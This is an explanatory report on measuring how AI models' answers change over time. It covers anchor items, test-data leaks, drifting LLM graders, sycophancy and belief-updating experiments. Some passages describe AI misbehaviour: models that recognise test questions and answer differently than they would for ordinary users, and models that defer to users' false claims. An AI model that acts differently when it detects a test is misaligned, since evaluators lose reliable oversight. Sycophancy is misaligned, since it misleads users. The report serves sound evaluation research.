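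Six or seven common systems gave 80% power to detect only slopes about 25% away from 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would require 31 common systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the range of scores could change those numbers considerably. An evaluator who estimates only a shift needs fewer common systems but has to assume that the slope is 1.

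### Ceilings and leaks

Anchors become less informative as models improve. If a model's ability is four units above a question's difficulty, it answers correctly 98% of the time, and a gain of one unit raises that only to 99%. On a question at the model's own level, the same gain would raise the rate from 50% to 73%. An evaluator would need about 14 times as many answers from the easy question to estimate ability with the same precision. Li and colleagues drop questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time on average. An evaluator who plans to use anchors for several years should include some that current models mostly get wrong.

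A leak can be more harmful because it can affect all the anchors at once. If the anchors and their answers enter the April models' training data, all five will look easier. The link will count this as higher ability, and the April scores will come out too high. The median cannot correct this, because all the anchors shift in the same direction.

Opoku and Banahene measured the effect of a leak by deliberately putting test problems into models' training data. They took 200 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. A language model wrote two new versions of each, with different names and wording but the same numbers and answer. They then trained four small open models on 1,000 texts that included 100 of the original problems, and kept the other 100 out of the training as controls. They trained each model four times with different random seeds. Because the training could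 also damage a model's general arithmetic, they subtracted the change on the 100 controls from the change on the leaked problems.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on new wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points |
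| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points |

A common test for leaks compares a model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases. Here, that test would have detected only 6 of the 25 points, because the models had learned more than the wording. The researchers estimate that the test misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%, so it may detect none of it. For StableLM, the difference between the two scores was in the wrong direction.

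The gain may differ in commercial models, because the models tested were small and the researchers concentrated the leaked problems in a short period of training. OLMo's gain also partly reflects a decline on the controls. In one run, its score on them fell by 34 points, with no comparable drop on the leaked problems. Still, a gain of 25 points, from 50% to 75%, equals 1.1 units on the Rasch scale, more than five times the correction in the medical example.

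Comparing scores on original and rewritten multiple-choice questions can miss a leak completely. The rewritten versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, kept the four answer options word for word. After a leak, StableLM gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewritten ones. It still gained 24 points when the options were reworded too.

In an earlier attempt on ARC, the leaked texts ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring used the probability the model assigned to each option's text. The model learned to favour the first option, and its accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions while rising by 4 on the controls. A leaked anchor can therefore become harder as well as easier, depending on how the leak and the test present the answer. The researchers disclose that they had planned to stop after this attempt whatever the result, but continued.

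Opoku and Banahene also looked for signs of leaked wording in five open models that they had not altered, and found none on either benchmark. But their rule for reporting a leak would have detected a 10-point advantage on the public wording in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, so the lack of reported leaks provides little assurance that public questions are safe to use as anchors.

### When a model recognises an anchor as a test

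A model may be familiar with an anchor without answering it more accurately. Phi-3-mini, one of the five models, was more confident when answering the public ARC questions than the rewritten ones, but it was almost equally accurate on both. This was the only such difference in ten comparisons, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

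A model might also detect a test from a question's format and answer more carefully or cautiously than it would for an ordinary user. If it does this equally often in March and April, the waves are still comparable, although the answers may not represent what users see. The comparison fails if the April version detects tests more often, because many anchors could then shift together, as they do after a leak. The risk is greatest for questions about opinions or the model's own conduct, because its answers to these can change without new knowledge.

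An evaluator can check for this by asking every anchor in two forms, once as a test question and once as a message a user might send. If the gap between the two sets of answers grows from March to April, recognition is a possible cause. But the new version may just be more sensitive to format, so a wider gap doesn't confirm recognition.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains | Main cost |
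|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Leaks from published tests | The provider of a hosted model receives the questions | Writing many questions that outsiders can't inspect |
| Paraphrases | Memorised wording | Memorised answers and methods | New wordings may be harder or easier |
| Rotation | Leaks, expired facts and ceilings | Leaks while an item is in use | Errors build up from link to link |
| Closed-book anchors | Answers the system finds by searching | Answers it learned in training | No information about how it uses retrieved documents |

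A test needs many private items. Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 maths problems and 40 science questions that no model could have seen, to measure how much a rewrite alone changes a score. Their detection rates were low, partly because these sets were too small. With 800 public problems and 200 private ones, they would detect a 10-point advantage on GSM8K 58% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend a private set at least as large as the public one.

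Results on the private questions also showed that paraphrases are not interchangeable. When models answered the private science questions by giving a letter, two of the five scored 8.8 points higher on the original wording than on the rewrites. These questions had never been public, so a leak could not explain the gap. An evaluator who replaced an anchor with a paraphrase could mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

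With rotation, the evaluator replaces some anchors in each wave but keeps enough old ones to link the waves. NAEP published roughly half of its 1970–71 reading questions and kept the rest for later rounds. After the anomaly, Zwick and colleagues recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Rotation makes long comparisons less precise. If each monthly link has an independent standard error of 0.1 units, a chain of twelve has a standard error of about 0.35. The evaluator can limit this error by keeping a few anchors for the whole year.

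Sometimes the test procedure has to change. When this happened to NAEP in 2003–04, it ran its old and new procedures in parallel, and the results differed by only a few points. For an AI system, the evaluator can ask the questions using both procedures in one wave, which doubles the work for that wave but measures the effect of the change directly.

Closed-book anchors matter most for search-enabled assistants, which might find an answer key online. Evaluators can use them only if they can turn search off. For a monthly test, the best choice is probably a slowly rotated set of private closed-book questions whose answers do not change. Paraphrasing public questions is the weakest remedy for leaks, because most of a leak's effect may carry over to the paraphrases.

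### Opinions and probabilities

Ability models need questions with correct answers. They can also use probabilities, which *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines with right-or-wrong marks. A model that gives the correct option a 90% probability can count as more able than one that gives it 55%. But the heart drug question has no answer key in April, so an assistant that answers 80% does not count as more able than one that answers 30%. Fitting a Rasch model to such answers would treat optimism about drugs as ability.

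A similar model can fit opinions if many questions measure the same attitude, such as caution about new treatments, and everyone agrees which answers express more of it. The evaluator would have to check that the answers to these questions change together. If an update makes the assistant more cautious about surgery and less cautious about vaccines, a single caution score could stay the same while most of the answers change.

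A scale developed for people may also fit AI systems poorly. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers to a questionnaire with those a language model gave while playing various personas. It measured fit with infit, which is about 1 when answers vary around a statistical model's predictions as much as expected. For the language model, infit was below 0.70 on six of the seven questions in each part of the questionnaire. No question had an infit that low when the researchers simulated answers from the statistical model they had fitted to people. The language model's answers varied less than the human scale predicts, so the scale's standard errors could be misleading for those answers.

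Probabilities from different waves are on the same scale, from 0 to 100%, so the evaluator can compare the heart drug's 30% directly with its 80%. But averages are comparable only if they cover the same questions. If the assistant gives an average of 40% for ten drugs in March and 55% for ten others in April, the April drugs may simply be more promising. The evaluator should calculate the change for each question that appears in both waves, then average those changes. If the assistant replies in prose, the percentages also depend on how the grader interprets the replies, so the grader needs anchors of its own.

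## How can evaluators tell that the grader has changed?

A new version of a grader may give the same reply about the heart drug a higher score than the old version did. It may also categorise replies differently. Suppose a grader sorts replies about a sugar tax into support, oppose and neutral. If an updated version counts "the evidence leans in favour, though opinions differ" as support instead of neutral, the assistant will seem to have taken a side even though its replies haven't changed.

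Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured such a change in Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. The service rated about 21,700 prompts in a public collection as toxic in 2020, but only about 11,700 when the researchers resubmitted the collection in February 2023.

Language models used as graders change as well, and a newer version may be a worse grader. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading search results. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human grades on one test set fell from 56% to 36%. With different instructions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39% to 45%.

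To tell whether the grader has changed, evaluators need it to score text that the current assistant did not write. Control questions can't distinguish a new grader from a new model, because either can shift the scores of exposed and control questions together.

### Freezing the replies and their human scores

Li's *Who Drifted* bases its method on such text. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside a few hundred replies and has people score them. These replies, called anchors, and their human scores never change. During monitoring, the current grader rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth new reply.

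Each time the grader scores an anchor, the evaluator subtracts the human score from the grader's score. Suppose the grader initially scores the anchors 2 points higher than people do, on average. If the gap later averages 10 points, the grader has become 8 points more generous. An e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, raises an alarm when the gap has moved too far from its starting value in either direction. A separate main monitor raises an alarm when the scores of new replies fall.

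The assistant has no part in producing the anchors, so the grader reads the same stored text even if the assistant changes or goes offline. Apart from chance, only a change in the grading can shift the gap. Grading includes the grader's instructions and the program that extracts a score from its output, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that these can also alter a result. Li's settings limit the risk of a false alarm from the anchors to 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

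If the grader rescored every anchor each time, the human scores would cancel out of the comparison, and evaluators could detect a change by comparing the grader's new scores with its earlier ones. Human scores are still useful because they reduce the noise when the grader scores only one anchor each time. They also show whether a new grader is closer to people's judgement than the old one.

The method returns one of three verdicts:

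| Main monitor | Anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | "None" |
| Alarm or no alarm | Alarm before the main monitor's, or within a set period after it | "Judge" (the grader changed) |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of that period | "System" (the assistant changed) |

### Why the anchors have to be fast

A stricter grader lowers the scores of new replies too, so it can set off the main monitor even though the assistant is unchanged. If the anchors have not raised an alarm by the end of the waiting period, which Li calls the guard window, the method wrongly attributes the drop in scores to the assistant.

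Li tested this by making a grader artificially harsher in simulated streams of 1,200 items. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per twenty items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on another. The main monitor received six new grades for every anchor grade, so it usually reached its threshold first. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five items, the errors fell to 0 and 5.

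A longer guard window also helps, but it delays the warning when the assistant really has got worse. An evaluator who works in monthly waves can avoid the race by rescoring all the anchors before interpreting any new scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the changes in individual anchor scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 anchors, the average change has a standard error of 0.014, so the evaluator would detect an average shift of 0.04 four times in five.

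### Two real changes of grader

Li then tried two real changes to the grader on two public datasets with human scores, HelpSteer2 (replies from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it stricter instructions, such as choosing the lower score when torn between two. That lowered average scores by up to 0.15 for assistant replies and 0.23 for summaries.

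| Change of grader | Dataset | Runs with the verdict "judge" |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Assistant replies | 60 of 60 |
| New version | Summaries | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | Assistant replies | 110 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions | Summaries | 120 of 120 |

The results for stricter instructions come from runs with the longest guard window, 300 items. With a window of 50, the method was right in 91 of 120 runs on assistant replies and 115 of 120 on summaries. In the text, Li gives the best result on summaries as 240 of 240, but the results table contains only 120 such runs.

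The 60 of 60 result shows that the anchors can detect a small change, but it is weak evidence that they can attribute one correctly. The main monitor looked only for falling scores, and a more lenient grader raises them, so a wrong "system" verdict was very unlikely. That verdict would be more likely if an evaluator were watching for changes in both directions, as with the heart drug. The stricter instructions are a better test of attribution because they pushed the main monitor towards a false alarm.

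Li also ran the usual check on the same anchor scores, which tests the most recent scores at the 5% level each time a new one arrives. When nothing had changed, this check gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant replies and 67% of the streams of summaries. The e-process gave a false alarm in 3% of each.

### When the grader and the system both change

The method has no separate verdict for cases where the grader and the system change at the same time. In half of the 120 runs with stricter instructions, Li had also made the system worse, and the table still counts "judge" as the right answer. Li reasons that scores from a changed grader are no longer good evidence about the system, so a "judge" verdict does not rule out a decline in the system. The rule also returns "judge" for every later fall in scores until the evaluator sets a new baseline, so a real decline months afterwards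 would get the same label.

Anchors can also miss changes in the grader. Li pools them across topics, so a change that affected only medical replies might go unnoticed. An evaluator who cares about the heart drug should use anchors about drugs.

### When the average hides the change

Li's method tracks the average gap, but a grader can change a great deal while its average barely moves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals, which were adapted from machine-learning conference submissions. It compares results on 48 anchor proposals, some chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, with results on a larger pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

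| Change of version | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. The graders also changed in very different ways that the averages don't show. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, and these shifts largely cancelled in its average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, but it had mostly lost the ability to turn its assessment into a number.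 The same version spread its scores normally on code reviews, so a grader that passes a check on one kind of text may fail on another.

The gap may exist because the two versions knew different things about the proposals. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma by giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal. If missing knowledge had caused the gap, the facts should have closed it, but it shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. As a placebo, they also tried general facts about the research area instead. These shrank the gap more, by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, although only the Qwen result was statistically clear. The small effect of the proposal facts therefore seems to come from adding any list to the prompt. The experiment doesn't fully rule out missing knowledge, because another model had extracted the facts, and they matched only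 about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had found.

The right repair depends on the kind of change. If every score has moved by about the same amount, the evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale. Qwen came closest to this, but a conversion could correct only its average score, because the changes in individual proposals' scores varied widely, partly by chance. A straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of that variation. If two proposals with the same old score now get different scores, as happened most clearly with Gemma, no conversion can work and the evaluator has to rescore the old material. Zhang and Yang advise against using a grader like the new Mistral at all.

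Suppose a new grader exaggerates when scoring replies about the heart drug, giving a cautious reply 20 instead of 30 and a hopeful one 80 instead of 70. Its average gap from the human scores on a balanced set of anchors would not change, but a rise from 30 to 70 would look like a rise from 20 to 80. The evaluator can detect this by calculating the gap separately for anchors with low, medium and high human scores.

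The anchors should also resemble the replies under test. Gemma's anchors overstated its shift, but in a later test the anchors understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the pool.

### Rescoring every answer with one grader

A simpler remedy is to store every reply and have one grader score both waves together with the same instructions and settings. This also helps after a "judge" verdict, because any remaining difference between the waves can't come from a change of grader.

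In the drug case, the March grader scored the March replies at 30 and the April grader scored the April replies at 80. Suppose the April grader now scores the stored March replies at 45. Using the April grader for both months, the rise is 35 points, not 50. The trial's likelihood ratio of 6 would justify moving from 45% to 83%, so the assistant moved slightly too little. The earlier finding that it had moved too far came from mixing two graders.

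Rescoring doesn't show which scale is right, so the evaluator also needs human scores. If people read the March replies as meaning 30%, and the April grader adds 15 points to every score, then the April replies mean 65%, which is 7 points short of the 72% that the trial justifies.

Rescoring can change published conclusions. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and one moved from 35th place to 23rd. They recommend that maintainers of such benchmarks rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed.

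Changing the grader sometimes affects models' rankings less than their scores. When *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as grader, most models' scores on answerable questions fell. The new ranking on one measure of accuracy correlated at 0.91 with the original, but on another measure the correlation was only 0.66.

An evaluator who has to choose between an old and a new grader has some evidence for choosing the new one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders to pick the correct answer from a pair. On maths problems, all the graders trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers. Graders trained on newer models' answers did about as well on the older answers as graders trained on those older answers. But these graders were specially trained,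 and the new Mistral is a reason to check any replacement against human scores first.

### Mistakes that survive a fixed grader

Subtracting one wave from the other removes a grader's errors only if they affect both waves equally. Suppose the grader treats "a benefit cannot be ruled out" as mildly favourable, and an update makes the assistant use that phrase more often. The scores will rise in April even though neither the assistant's estimate nor the grader has changed. The length and order of answers can also affect the grader's judgments. Yang and colleagues found that one fairly accurate grader, MiniMax-M2.7, changed its choice between two answers 14.7% of the time when they swapped the order.

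On factual questions, a grader can share a mistake with the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers used some of the models as graders, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when it had the question wrong itself. If an update corrects a mistake that the assistant shared with the grader, the assistant's score will fall, and an unchanged grader will repeat the error every time the evaluator rescores the replies.

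Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each picked the better response 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimated that the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Asking one grader repeatedly can add even less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, taking a majority of five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

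Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that graders share. When evaluators compare waves, that set has to include new replies, because examples chosen in March can't show how the grader handles phrases the assistant began using in April. Suppose the fixed grader scores a sample of March replies 5 points higher than people do, and a sample of April replies 15 points higher. Then 10 points of the apparent rise are grading error. People's standards can also shift between months, so the same people should score both samples together, in random order and without dates.

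## Do models update on good evidence and resist bad evidence?

An evaluator can use control questions, anchor items and a checked grader to show that the heart trial probably caused the assistant's new answer, but this approach depends on whatever news arrives. The evaluator can also supply the evidence in a controlled-evidence experiment, which means turning search off, keeping the model, settings and question fixed, and varying only a passage of text before the question. The evaluator then knows exactly what the model received and can choose how strong the evidence is.

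### What to compare the trial with

If the assistant moves from 30% to 72% after reading the trial, it may have weighed the results, or it may raise its figure after any favourable remark about the drug. To find out which, the evaluator asks the question with several passages, repeating it about 20 times with each to distinguish real differences from noise. The table compares the justified answers with those of two hypothetical models that behave badly. The likelihood ratio is 6 for the favourable trial, 1/6 for the unfavourable one, and only 1.1 for the user's remark.

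| Text before the question | Justified answer | Model that never moves | Model that follows any claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A trial of the migraine drug | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A user's remark that the heart drug works | 32% | 30% | 72% |
| The favourable heart trial | 72% | 30% | 72% |
| An equally strong unfavourable trial | 7% | 30% | 7% |

The model that never changes its answer would get a perfect stability score in a month without news, and an evaluator would see its fault only by testing it on the two heart trials. The model that follows any claim responds correctly to both trials and fails only when it accepts the user's remark. An evaluator therefore needs to include both passages that should change the answer and passages that should not, and to report the results for both.

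The same method can fill the two empty cells in the drug example, where the evaluator had seen only the March model without the trial and the April model with it. If the provider still offers the March model, the evaluator can test it with the trial and test the April model without it. Suppose the March model then answers 70% and the April model 38%. The trial alone accounts for 40 of the 50 points and the model update alone for 8. The other 2 arise only when both are present.

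### Do models defer to users or to evidence?

Shapira and colleagues used this design to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of the wrong option that a separate model rated most plausible. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They kept the claim the same but varied its source, which could be the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

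Models followed experts, reference works and tools far more often than they followed the user, so a tendency to please the user can't be the only influence on their answers. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy rate for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had some special influence, because models followed a bare claim from the user more often than the same claim from a friend.

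Less reassuringly, most models followed an answer nearly as often when the user merely said a tool had returned it as when the tool had actually returned it.

The researchers also told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that its score depended only on being correct. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. To check whether models had ignored the instruction, the researchers asked them who would see the reply. They also added a second decision in which the best choice depended on the audience, and found that models could use the information. This is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to win approval in the moment, but training on users' approval could still have created a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see the answer.

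Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a fault in a generally useful process. Models revise their answers in response to what they read, but give a user's unsupported opinion too much weight.

### Opus 5 resisted users but also resisted good sources

In another comparison, on half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and only 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. An evaluator who measured only responses to the user's suggestions would rank Opus 5 far ahead, and would miss that it also failed to adopt most suggestions from a credible source.

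Opus 5 therefore responded to a textbook or an expert almost as it did to a user's hunch. When a suggestion came from a credible source instead of the user, the odds of adopting it were about 1.4 times as high for Opus 5 and about 14 times as high for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was much more sensitive to source quality, but it also adopted users' suggestions far too easily, so neither model is clearly better at updating.

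Opus 5 may have been surer of its first answers, which would make it harder for anyone to persuade. To allow for this, the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within each model and looked at what else changed. They used system prompts that warned only about deferring to users and, for two open models, a method that alters the model's internal activity as it runs. Both also made models less willing to follow credible sources, and this drop correlated closely with the drop in sycophancy (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones).

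### What happens when researchers remove the weights behind sycophancy

To test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 replies from each model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set the weight to zero, using −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where the loss ℓ rises as a reply becomes less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the others to zero, out of billions in each model. None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source.

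| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way to the user on new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Movement toward the right answer after a reliable source gave it (log-odds) | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Zeroing 1,000 weights chosen for sycophancy reduced it, but also made the models respond less to reliable sources that were correcting a mistake. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because no score on twelve tests of other abilities fell by as much as 4 points. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left sycophancy almost unchanged. When the researchers chose weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Two sets of weights chosen for sycophancy from different examples overlapped by 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and the response to reliable sources have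 only partly shared mechanisms.

The experiment shows causation, while the comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could show only correlation. But some of the lost updating may have been excessive. A log-odds movement of 6.1 multiplies the odds by about 460, and 2.9 multiplies them by about 17. If a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and its errors fall evenly on the other options, its answer justifies multiplying the odds by only 27. Both models in the experiment are also small. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on other kinds of flattery, such as overpraising a user's poem.

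Shapira and colleagues want evaluators to measure both behaviours. Otherwise, a developer could make a model stubborn and report the drop in sycophancy as an improvement. For example, in one of their comparisons, a system prompt that warned Llama against sycophancy cut its rate of giving way to 21.8%, a much lower rate than removing the weights achieved, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 57% to 36%. They do not say how much weight a model should give to a user's claimed expertise or confidence, which depends on the stakes and on what the system is for.

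### When to revise, when to hold and what to ignore

In puzzles with a fixed set of possible answers, the evaluator can calculate exactly what a model should conclude at each step. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of these puzzles, guessing a hidden rule and finding a fault in an electrical circuit.

Suppose the hidden rule for three numbers is either "they rise", "they add up to more than 10" or "they lie within 5 of each other". The model learns that 1, 2, 3 fits the rule. Those numbers add up to 6, which eliminates the second rule. Next it learns that 3, 4, 5 also fits. Those numbers satisfy all three rules, so the model should not change its answer. Then it receives a correction saying that 1, 2, 3 does not fit after all. That eliminates the first and third rules and brings back the second. Finally, someone in authority insists that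 the numbers must rise. In the puzzle this is noise, and the model should ignore it.

The researchers counted three kinds of failure: changing an answer that should stay, failing to reach the new answer after a correction, and giving a wrong answer only when noise is present. They ran each test three times and counted it as failed if any run failed, which makes the rates look higher than they would for single runs. If the runs are independent, a rate of 47% means that about 19% of single runs fail. These are the rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

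| | Failed to hold | Failed to revise | Failed to ignore noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, original model | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Circuit, original model | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Hidden rule, after training on hidden rules | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Circuit, after training on hidden rules | 20% | 21% | 35% |

Chance explains part of the last column, because a model that often errs will sometimes solve the clean version of a puzzle and fail the noisy one. But the kind of noise also mattered. Appeals to authority did the most harm, followed by messages that encouraged the model in its own prediction, and then by time pressure and emotional appeals. Larger models also made mistakes. GPT-5.2 had a 20% error rate in a pilot with 135 noisy hidden-rule puzzles.

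Telling models to track the evidence and ignore everything else did not reliably help. Qwen3.5-9B's failures to revise on hidden-rule puzzles rose from 60% to 69% with that instruction. Training did help when the researchers rewarded the model for how closely its set of remaining answers matched the correct set, using only puzzles about holding and revising. The model also got better at ignoring noise, which it had not practised, and at the circuit puzzles. A model can therefore resist bad influences without becoming less responsive to good evidence, at least where the difference between them is clear.

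Outside a puzzle, the difference between evidence and noise is often unclear. The rules of the hidden-rule game make an expert's opinion noise, but it was legitimate evidence in the multiple-choice tests by Shapira and colleagues. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to filter out too much could stop responding to valid corrections.

### Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the answer

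Retracting evidence tests whether a model revises its answer when it should and keeps it if other evidence still supports it. Park and colleagues used a selection task in which priority outranks the highest score, then withdrew the winner's priority and asked again. In half the cases, the winner also had the highest score and should still have won, while in the other half someone else should have won.

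Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters almost always chose correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. A test with only cases where the answer should change would have made them look very good at belief revision, but a model that drops its answer after every retraction would also do well on it.

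Asking the models to give a brief reason before answering raised accuracy on the second kind of case to 74.5%. Some of the reasons show what went wrong. Once the candidate lost priority, the model dropped it from the comparison and chose between the other two. In the drug example, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a retracted trial as evidence that the drug fails.

Two sets of logic problems showed the same imbalance, but a set of stories about where people and objects are did not. In the stories, models that answered without reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should have changed. The selection task gives the clearest evidence because the models misjudged many problems in the other three tasks from the start. Explicit instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should have stayed the same by only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks.

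### Clinical judgement as a patient's condition changes

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* tests updating on records of real intensive-care patients. When the researchers added signs of improved breathing, a model's estimate of the risk of needing a ventilator fell by 12 to 26 points. They also added signs of worsening in three matching strengths, which raised the estimate by 16, 31 and 45 points.

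Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. An estimate of 30%, for example, can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. The researchers therefore divided each change by the room available in that direction. After this adjustment, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the signs were subtle, but it still responded more to worsening when they were moderate or strong. The stronger response to worsening may be a bias toward alarm, but it could also be partly justified. The experiment matched the size of the changes in the readings, but nobody calculated whether a drop in oxygen is as informative as an equal rise.

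A second experiment kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate, which the prompt presented as the model's own. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. Some dependence on an earlier estimate is reasonable under Bayes' rule, but these earlier estimates were invented, and the model already had the current readings. When the invented estimate pointed the wrong way, the new estimate was off by 59 points on average, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

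Real earlier estimates also reduced accuracy. When the model saw its own previous answer, its new estimate became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning the model that the earlier figure might be wrong or outdated slightly reduced its influence but made the new estimates less accurate. One rule worked better. It accepted the earlier answer's influence only when the patient's readings had clearly moved in the same direction, but this happened in fewer than 6% of cases.

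The experiments with altered readings and invented estimates mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small model that was barely better than guessing at predicting who would need a ventilator. Larger models may behave differently. Still, the evaluator of the heart drug should ask the April question in a new chat, because an earlier answer of 30% in the same chat could make the new one lower.

### How much should one scientific result count?

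The evidence in the medical experiment could be ranked by strength, but there was no correct size for each change in a model's answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* avoids this problem by using many real experiments with known outcomes. A model first gives the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, for example that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. It then sees up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gives a new probability after each. The result of the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis is withheld until scoring.

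The study measures the weight a model gives each result in decibans, a logarithmic measure of how much the odds changed. If a model moves from 50% to 80% after one result, the odds go from 1 to 4, a change of about 6 decibans. To check whether a change of that size was justified, the researchers find all the cases in which the model made a similar move and count how often the hypothesis turned out to be true. They compare this with how often it was true in cases that started at a similar probability but barely moved.

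If half of the hypotheses were true where the model hardly moved, 80% should be true where it moved by 6 decibans. If only 60% were true, the odds were 1.5, so the evidence was worth about 1.8 decibans and the model moved more than three times as far as it should have. The researchers summarise this comparison across updates of many sizes as a slope. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that the model overreacts.

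Every model overreacted. Qwen3-30B, when it answered without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so a move from 50% to 80% should have stopped at about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still had slopes below 1. The best slope, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities, and it was the only one statistically compatible with 1. Another trained version gave the most accurate forecasts overall but had a slope of only 0.41, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee that each update is the right size.

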